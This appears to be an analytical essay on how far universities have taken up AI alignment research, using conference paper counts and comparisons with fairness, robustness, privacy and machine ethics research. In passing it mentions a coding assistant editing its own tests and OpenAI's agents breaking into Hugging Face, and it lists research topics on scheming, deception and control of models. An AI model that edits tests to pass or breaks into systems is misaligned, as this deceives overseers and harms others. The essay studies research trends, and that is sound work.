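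*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could go wrong through honest mistakes. Many tasks in the field have no clear right answer, so the research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model that it sincerely believed was safe. University researchers could help by looking for such errors, but a professor who published a hundred automated experiments without understanding them would add to the problem.

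Companies can also automate work that universities can't attempt. Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 5 create the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which no university had access to. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the released model's 72%.

Automation gives alignment an advantage only over the fairness research of ten years ago, when people had to run every experiment. It doesn't favour alignment over fairness today. Social bias was one of the ten failures in the experiment, and the agents reduced it along with the rest.

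### The pull of company jobs

Commercial demand also gives companies a reason to hire the people who would otherwise teach alignment. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, report that friends and colleagues have left academic posts, including at their own universities, Stanford and Texas. An OpenAI figure they cite helps explain the attraction. The median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. Staff also use models months ahead of any available to the public. This account shows why people leave, but we can't estimate from friends' departures how many have left or how many of those worked on alignment.

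Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, see the same shift across AI research, as data, computing power and talent concentrate in private laboratories. They think universities can't compete at the technological frontier and should focus on judging research and keeping it reproducible. That advice suits alignment fairly well, because companies have an interest in believing their own models are safe.

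Alignment researchers probably have a stronger incentive to leave universities for technology companies than fairness researchers did. Companies hired fairness researchers too, and paid them better than universities did, but a fairness researcher who stayed at a university could still do most of the field's work with public data and an ordinary computer. An alignment researcher who stays gives up the higher salary and also access to the models and training records that some of the most important questions require, so even someone who cares only about the research has a reason to leave.

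Company jobs can also help universities, because students like subjects that lead to work. A department with a hundred applicants for an alignment course has a good reason to offer one, but it is difficult to find someone to teach it and supervise theses. Universities could therefore add courses and students in alignment but few permanent posts. Researchers who leave for companies may keep publishing, but their papers will add to alignment research without showing that universities have taken it up.

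## What conferences published from 2020 to 2025

In 2025, the main AI conferences accepted more papers on safety than on ethics, although alignment still lacked several of the conditions that had helped fairness. The fullest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences (four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics, including FAccT). Their safety category includes alignment, and fairness is the largest part of their ethics category.

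### How a language model sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro gave the title and abstract of every paper to DeepSeek, an open-weight language model, which worked in two stages:

1. It put each paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. When unsure, it had instructions to choose ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove a paper but not recover one. It put 8,374 papers in these two classes.
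2. A second version of the model read those papers again with much longer instructions. It scored how central ethics or safety was to each, chose one main topic, and recorded the methods and evidence. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which the concern was only a side note. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

They then repeated both stages on samples with Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should pass the first stage. On whether the concern was central enough they agreed 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers passed this test, so two models answering at random, but saying yes as often as these did, would have agreed about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement gets from chance (0) to perfection (1):

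κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

The models agreed only moderately on this point. One of the two researchers checked the 34 disagreements and sided with DeepSeek in 29. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size can't explain the difference between a few dozen papers and more than a thousand.

### The growth of safety papers

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
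| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |

The conferences themselves nearly tripled in size. If safety had merely kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 99 papers in 2025:

34 / 6,946 × 20,160 ≈ 99

The actual number of safety papers was 13 times higher. The same calculation for ethics gives 923 papers, and the actual number was 1.3 times higher. Safety therefore overtook ethics even though ethics did not shrink. Fairness papers stayed near 40% of ethics papers, or roughly 130 in 2020 and nearly 500 in 2025.

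Most of the rise in safety papers came late, with 160 published in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. This was all before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's law on frontier models took effect, and the Alignment Project awarded its first grants. The papers also didn't depend on identifiable victims. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and the safety share barely changed as the field grew. If academic uptake is measured by conference papers, safety research evidently didn't need a case like COMPAS or a law like the Civil Rights Act to achieve it.

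A second count suggests that the growth has continued. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that safety's share of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025. At the two that had published their 2026 papers, the share was 8.3%. The post uses nearly the same classes as the first count and another version of DeepSeek, so it would probably repeat any systematic mistake in that count.

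Fairness researchers founded their own conference, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. About 97% of the safety papers studied in *Whose Safety?* appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Safety researchers therefore mostly had to satisfy reviewers from outside their field, which may have influenced what they chose to study.

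### What the safety papers study

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training: training a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness: resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
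| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control: preventing harm by a model that may be working against its developer | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Eight other topics | 172 | 7.9% |

The first three topics make up 72% of the total. Scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biorisk together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers. These four topics are the closest to the catastrophes that alignment researchers warn about in public.

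The LessWrong post has a higher share of papers on these four topics, but still only 4% (101 of 2,328). Its 2026 papers may explain part of the difference, but the difference also shows how much the count for a small category depends on the classifier.

Researchers published six safety papers on agent foundations in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The subject's share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. This fits Critch's expectation that agent foundations would still be badly neglected in 2030.

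The group of topics that includes interpretability also grew, from 19 papers to more than 400, while its share of safety papers fell from 56% to about 33%. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew faster, rising from 18% to 60% of safety papers.

A similar ranking existed before the boom. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases of academic literature for work published from 1985 to 2019. Interpretability and explainability contributed most of the growth. Value alignment was a small topic but growing quickly. There was little work on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by a route its designers didn't intend, or on whether a system will let people interrupt it. The comparison is loose because much of that literature concerned decision trees and other older methods. Juric and colleagues also counted fairness as part of technical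 AI safety, which neither community would be likely to do today.

### What counts as evidence

Silva and Oduro also recorded how each paper supported its claims. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
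| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Most ethics papers also rely on automated metrics, which is unsurprising because the field developed using the Adult dataset. But about one in ten ethics papers studies people, which very few safety papers do. Only about 17 of the 2,182 safety papers draw on a system in real use.

Studies of people are rare partly because academics lack access to company data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only companies hold the logs of how people use their models and the internal reports of what went wrong. But access isn't enough. The paper's search found that high-stakes uses and risks of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, were the subject of 6% of generative AI papers from six leading US universities and only 4% of those from five AI companies,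 which have the logs. A company has little to gain from publishing evidence that a plaintiff could use against it. Some studies of people also don't need logs. For example, a professor could recruit 50 programmers and watch whether they notice a coding assistant editing its tests.

### Do the missing conditions explain the choice of topics?

Three differences between fairness and alignment could each produce the list of topics above.

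If researchers avoid problems that have no agreed test, conferences should have published many papers on red-teaming and few on scalable oversight. If researchers lack access to frontier models, they would probably favor topics they can study on open-weight models, including interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. If many referees doubt the danger that alignment research is meant to prevent, researchers would probably choose topics with ordinary uses, such as making chatbots resist manipulation.

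The three explanations predict nearly the same list, so the list as a whole can't show which is right. Two of the smallest topics are more informative. Agent foundations is mostly mathematics and doesn't require a frontier model, so access can't explain why it didn't grow, though the other two explanations can. The same is true of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. One such fault, emergent misalignment, appears in models small enough to run on a laptop, yet only three of the 2,182 papers have model organisms as their main topic. Doubts about the danger, or about how to judge the work, probably matter at least as much here as access does.

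### Rival explanations

The spread of language models could account for much of the growth without any new interest in safety. *Whose Safety?* counts a paper on fooling a narrow image classifier as reliability research and a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety research. A professor who switched from image classifiers to chatbots in 2023 therefore added to the safety count while doing much the same work.

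Similarly, research on alignment training doesn't necessarily reflect concern about loss of control. *A genealogy of AI safety*, another LessWrong post, used rough searches of preprints to count papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributed the rise to the method becoming standard practice in machine learning. Many of the researchers presumably wanted to build a better chatbot, which is a good reason to study alignment.

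Research into how models represent things and reason counts as safety even when the model is a toy, so switching to chatbots wouldn't move an interpretability paper from one class to another. Interpretability's share of all accepted papers grew to more than seven times its 2020 level. Language models may have made the subject more interesting, but the classification rules didn't cause this growth.

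The definition of safety affects the totals even more. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow one, based on how AI companies use the word in their safety frameworks. They compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had counted papers from many of the same conferences. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, DeepSeek in its first stage classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies' labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers.

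Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly because they follow an older agenda, which also covers robustness to unfamiliar data, formal verification and explainability in general. Their search terms include "testing" and "validation", although a language model then removed papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics. They counted almost as many pure safety papers (2,874) as pure ethics papers (2,959) over the whole period, even without the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. On the narrow definition, safety passed ethics only in 2025, by 69 papers. The year in which safety overtook ethics therefore depends largely on how safety is defined.

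Even broader categories give much larger totals. In *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses one such category and counts 11,829 articles with at least one US author between 2019 and 2024, in journals and conferences of all kinds. Annual US output grew by 66% over that period. Depending on the definition, publication counts can be used to argue either that universities embraced AI safety long ago or that they have only just discovered it.

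The method probably also undercounts the rarest topics. Each paper is counted under one main topic, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's internals may count only as interpretability. DeepSeek also received only the title and abstract, and an author who expects sceptical referees might describe the paper there as a study of reliability and mention scheming only in the body.

Much of the relevant work never reaches a conference's main track. *Whose Safety?* excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which probably contain many evaluations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection, because recent safety research often appears there or on blogs. Juric and colleagues noticed the same habit in 2020 and reported that the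 Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work. METR's reports on misbehaving agents would not appear in any of these conference counts.

The count of 28 papers is a poor estimate of how much research exists on scheming, control and dangerous capabilities, but a better one of how much had become ordinary conference work by 2025. The difference matters to doctoral students because a university that hires computer scientists for their conference papers may give little credit for a blog post, however good.

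### Universities or companies?

Neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller separate university authors from company authors, so their counts alone can't show that academia took up safety. In principle, all 1,282 papers from 2025 could have come from companies.

Strauss and colleagues counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) produced 795, and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced 383. These papers made up 12% of the universities' generative AI research papers and 16% of the companies'. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a broader count, in which the three largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

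The companies had more influence per paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The companies also concentrated on alignment and testing, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. Strauss and colleagues use a broad category that includes bias, and they chose six unusually strong universities, so the figures don't show what a typical computer science department does.

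The affiliations in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* support this. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic, so at most about one in ten had an author from any of these companies. The post also found links to organisations or funders on a list of safety groups for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of 954 in 2026. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the conclusion.

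So most of the growth came from people outside the community that first worried about AI catastrophe. This weakens the complaint that AI safety is a small circle of like-minded people with the same funders, at least for the topics that conferences publish. It is still unclear how many of the newcomers work at universities and how many at companies that aren't on the list. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers AI in general, but its method of extracting author information from conference papers could settle the question.

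### Two communities

Co-authorship records suggest that few fairness researchers brought alignment into universities, although they already had posts, students and a conference. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and studied the 4,564 authors who had at least two. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, compared with about 50% if authors had chosen partners without regard to community.

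The 83.1% figure seems to leave out many people. Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of these regular authors as mixed, because their papers contain terms from both fields. But 83.1% follows exactly from their separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) if the calculation ignores mixed authors or assigns them to one side. There is a real divide between specialists, but about half of the regular authors don't specialize in just one field.

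Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a general pattern in co-authorship, in which a few senior people sign many papers.

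The results for distance are also mixed. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was only 15.0%, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

The two fields differ more in what their papers discuss than in who writes them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. The papers that engaged seriously with the other field often discussed whose values an AI system should follow. None of them dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject on which safety researchers had published hundreds of papers.

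## How far one case can support a forecast

Fairness research had visible harms, public datasets, small models, existing law and agreement that the problem was real, so its history alone can't show which of these it needed. Comparing it with three related subjects can help, because adversarial robustness and machine ethics each lacked some of these advantages, while differential privacy had them all. The comparison is reasonable, since FORC (2026), a symposium for mathematical research on computing and society, lists fairness, differential privacy, robustness and AI alignment in the same call for papers.

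### Adversarial robustness

In 2013, researchers showed that they could make an image classifier misidentify a photograph it had previously recognised by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model fail, and *adversarial robustness* is the ability to resist such inputs.

In the standard version of the problem, an attacker may change every pixel, but only by a small amount ε. Given a model f and an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that:

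f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

A typical limit is 8/255, so a colour value between 0 and 255 can change by at most 8. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within this limit. Since nobody can try every possible change, researchers often report the share that the model still labels correctly under their best attack.

Anyone could download a standard set of labelled photographs, train a small network and publish a numerical result that reviewers understood. Researchers also shared software for comparing attacks and defences, and Google Brain ran a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, according to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022).

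Adversarial examples had few recorded victims. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) described a "torrent" of papers on defences and complained that most of them studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers don't mind, so he doesn't need to make his changes invisible. Gilmer and colleagues reported, in a passage quoted in Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, that they could not find one compelling case in which an attacker did need to. Spammers and malware writers were real attackers, but most of the new papers had little connection with the older research on stopping them.

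Many researchers knew this and had other reasons for the work. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the small-change game the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists find convenient to study. The paper recommends the game for basic research because the problem is clear and difficult, but says it is not a current security problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that robustness can be a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance.

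Carlini's (2018) public list of papers on adversarial examples had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list with an automatic classifier, which found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The newer entries include many attacks on chatbots and AI agents, so the subject has changed along with the technology.

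### Differential privacy

Deleting names from a set of records doesn't make it anonymous. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney picked out the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching supposedly anonymous data with a list of voters. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition of what it would mean to protect people from this sort of inference. A randomised procedure M is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S:

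P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

One person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. Suppose a bank wants to know how many of its customers gamble. Each customer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A gambler says yes with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The bank can't be sure about any individual, but it can estimate the total. If a share p of customers gamble, the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so 35% yes answers would suggest that about 20% gamble.

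Privacy violations caused visible harm, and laws on medical records and national censuses already required confidentiality. Later in 2006, the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon identified one of them. Differential privacy also reached an important use outside the journals when the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census.

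The AOL case followed the definition, much as the COMPAS story followed the first fairness papers.

*Whose Safety?* counted 949 papers on privacy and 1,778 on fairness and discrimination at the ten conferences it examined between 2020 and 2025. Not all of the privacy papers use the 2006 definition. Privacy papers make up almost half of all ethics papers at NeurIPS (the current name of NIPS) and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Reviewers there are used to judging theorems and experiments, so a subject with a precise definition probably suits them.

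### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is research on building machines that make moral decisions, such as a care robot that must decide whether to tell a doctor that a patient is refusing medicine. It received plenty of public attention. Newspapers ran debates about whom a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid everyone, and the Moral Machine, an online survey on that question, collected about 40 million answers.

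*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) surveyed 49 papers that had put such ideas into practice, which described 48 systems. The papers came from a search of eight databases, which returned 706 results, and a further search by hand. The 49 papers are a minimum for the field, because the survey left out purely theoretical work.

Researchers had no common experiment. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) found no consensus on the best method, how to check that a system works, or which ethics to build into it. If one robot follows a list of duties and another adds up benefits and harms, each may do what its designer wanted, and a referee has no agreed way to judge which is better. Four years later, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) still described the area as not very large, with papers scattered across a wide range of venues.

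But part of the subject may have continued under the name "alignment". Companies that train chatbots also have to decide how a machine should respond to moral questions, and researchers now publish this work under that name.

### What four cases can show

| | Fairness | Adversarial robustness | Differential privacy | Machine ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harms | Yes | Few | Yes | Few |
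| Public data or a precise shared measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small models or programs are enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing law | Yes | Little | Yes | Little |
| Agreement that the problem is real | Yes | On the errors, less on the security risk | Yes | Public concern, but no agreed task |
| Papers | 1,778 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 13,697 on a public list by September 2025 | 949 on privacy of all kinds, same ten conferences | 49 on working systems by 2020 |

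The counts cover different years and kinds of publication, so they support only a rough ranking. Still, robustness shows that a subject can produce thousands of papers even when few people have been harmed and few laws apply. Machine ethics had public concern and cheap experiments, but these weren't enough to produce a literature of that size.

The three subjects that grew all had data or a measure that researchers shared, and machine ethics did not. It is tempting to conclude that this is the condition that matters. But with five conditions and four cases, one condition could easily fit by luck. Suppose that none of them matters and that each subject has each condition with probability one half. A given condition then matches the record of growth in all four subjects with probability 1/16, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is:

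1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 28%

The person filling in the table also knows which subjects grew, and may score doubtful entries to fit. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a large field has more people to build datasets and software. This is less of a concern for robustness, because the standard sets of labelled photographs existed before the field grew. It is therefore plausible that a shared measure matters, and there is better evidence for this than for the idea that victims or law matter, but four cases can't establish it.

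### Four errors in using the precedent

People looking for an example of a subject that universities took up will naturally think of fairness, because it succeeded, and few will think of machine ethics. Suppose that 20 subjects once had the same advantages and universities took up four of them. Anyone who studied only those four would conclude that the advantages always lead to success, when they did so only one time in five. A fair test has to include failures. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers young fields that philanthropists had tried to enlarge, and it includes cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as examples of what can go wrong.

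Counting advantages from one event as independent is also an error. ProPublica's release of the COMPAS data gave fairness researchers identifiable victims, a public dataset and a prediction task that a tiny model could handle. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 10 that universities will take up a subject, and doubles them for each advantage. Five advantages raise the odds to 32 to 10, a probability of 76%. If three of the five came from the same event, the forecaster should count them as one, which brings the odds down to 8 to 10, a probability of 44%.

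The same error can make alignment's prospects look worse than they are. One chance event may give a subject all three advantages it lacks. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face produced a victim and a lawsuit, but it gave outsiders no equivalent of the COMPAS file.

Forecasters may also wrongly assume that the conditions of 2016 are permanent. In 2016, US agencies enforced the law on disparate impact, but several have since stopped. Most fairness researchers then studied small models that they could train themselves, whereas those who study bias in frontier models today have the same trouble getting access as alignment researchers. If fairness research were starting in 2026, it would have fewer advantages than it had ten years ago.

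The most serious error is to predict the number of papers when the concern is whether a particular problem will be solved. Someone who worries that AI systems will deceive their overseers wants to know whether researchers will find a way to prevent it, and a thousand papers on other topics won't help. Research on robustness is a discouraging example of many papers producing few solutions. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Carlini counted several hundred papers that proposed defences and reported that other researchers had quickly broken most of them. A defence might score 60% against its inventor's attack and 5% against a better one.

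Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, concluded that even the simple version of the problem, involving tiny changes to images, remained largely unsolved after about a decade of work. They expected slower progress on language models, where it is harder to define an attack or measure its success. The failed defences taught researchers how to test a defence properly, but the number of papers was a very poor guide to how close anyone was to a solution.

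### A forecast from 2020

A reader in January 2020 could have used fairness as a model to predict alignment's growth, giving alignment 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the five conditions. The last column shows the scores she might have given in 2025.

| Condition | January 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harms | 0: a boat going in circles in a video game | 0: still few cases with identifiable victims |
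| Public data and agreed measures | 0: few tests that reviewers knew | 2: many tests of refusal, honesty and sycophancy |
| Small models | 1: available, but too weak to show most of the feared behaviour | 2: open-weight chat models |
| Existing law | 0: none on loss of control | 0: the first duties came too late to affect most of the year's papers |
| Agreement that the problem is real | 1: strong in a small community, weak outside | 1: more common, still disputed |
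| Total | 2 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |

Fairness would score 9 or 10 on the same scale, so she predicts that alignment will grow more slowly. As a generous upper limit, she lets safety papers, the category that includes alignment, grow as fast as ethics papers. Ethics papers went on to increase 3.8 times by 2025, so her limit turns out to be:

34 × 3.8 ≈ 130 safety papers

The conferences published 1,282, about ten times as many. For volume, her forecast was badly wrong.

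It was a much better guide to the content of research. She would have expected researchers to avoid deception, control and dangerous capabilities, because these topics had no agreed tests and many people doubted the danger. She was right about what the conferences would accept, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 were mainly about one of these topics or biorisk.

Her main mistake was to assume that alignment researchers would keep studying systems that didn't exist yet. When companies released capable language models, researchers got real systems to study, tests to run on them, and commercial reasons to improve them. The COMPAS release had likewise given fairness research several advantages at once.

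This doesn't explain the whole error, because even the 2025 score of 5 is well below the score for fairness and would not have led her to predict faster growth. She also gave too much weight to victims and law by counting every condition equally. She could have seen this at the time, since the list of papers on adversarial examples had already passed 1,000 even though neither victims nor law had contributed much to its growth.

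She could also have ignored the conditions and looked at trends. Juric and colleagues found, in data collected on 26 January 2020, strong growth in robustness, only slight growth in fairness, and a sudden rise in value alignment from "relative obscurity". A reader who expected value alignment to keep rising would have forecast volume better than one who worked through the checklist.

Robustness now looks like a better precedent for alignment than fairness does. Robustness researchers wrote many papers about the version of their problem that was easiest to test, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was still urging them to look beyond it. But picking robustness today because it fits the known result is much the same mistake as picking fairness because it succeeded. The precedent needs to predict something that nobody knows yet. For example, robustness suggests that control and deception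 will still be a small share of conference papers on safety in 2028, even if researchers publish far more on safety overall.

### Papers that nobody had to write

That prediction will be harder to check by counting papers, because AI can now write them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

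STOC's organisers say AI has made it much easier to produce papers that advance or solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why anyone studies it. They expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. The number of submissions listed exceeds that range, even though STOC limited each author to five, made all submissions public and required a 20-to-30-minute video for each. An author must present the video in person, and STOC lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

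Many of these papers may be good. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at the major theory conferences, is becoming more common. A count of papers can therefore still be some guide to how much research exists, but it is a much weaker guide to how many people have taken up a subject. In 2016, a paper on fairness usually meant that somebody had spent months on the problem and could teach it to a student, whereas a paper in 2027 may have required only a weekend's computing budget.

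Fairness research will be affected too. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main fairness conference banned AI-generated text for its 2026 meeting but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it.

The counts for 2020 to 2025 were probably little affected, since the surge in submissions at STOC came later, but counts for the next few years will be. ICLR, one of the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*, had about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's organisers. In 2025 it published 3,703 papers, or about 31% of submissions. At the same rate it would publish about 18,500 in 2027, nearly as many as all ten conferences together in 2025. ICLR may well accept a smaller share, but then the count will depend on how many papers the conference has room for as well as on what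 researchers study.

Using safety's share of all papers would remove AI's effect on output only if AI sped up every subject equally. It probably helps most where a computer can score the result. Suppose a field publishes 90 papers on topics with automatic tests and 10 on scheming, and AI triples only the first number. Scheming's share falls from 10% to 3.6%, even though interest in it hasn't declined.

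It would be better to measure academic uptake by counting professors with permanent posts, students who finish a thesis on alignment, and courses that a department offers every year. These figures take more work to collect than a list of papers. They may also miss a boom at first, because a university can't triple its professors quickly, but a brief surge of interest is less likely to distort them.
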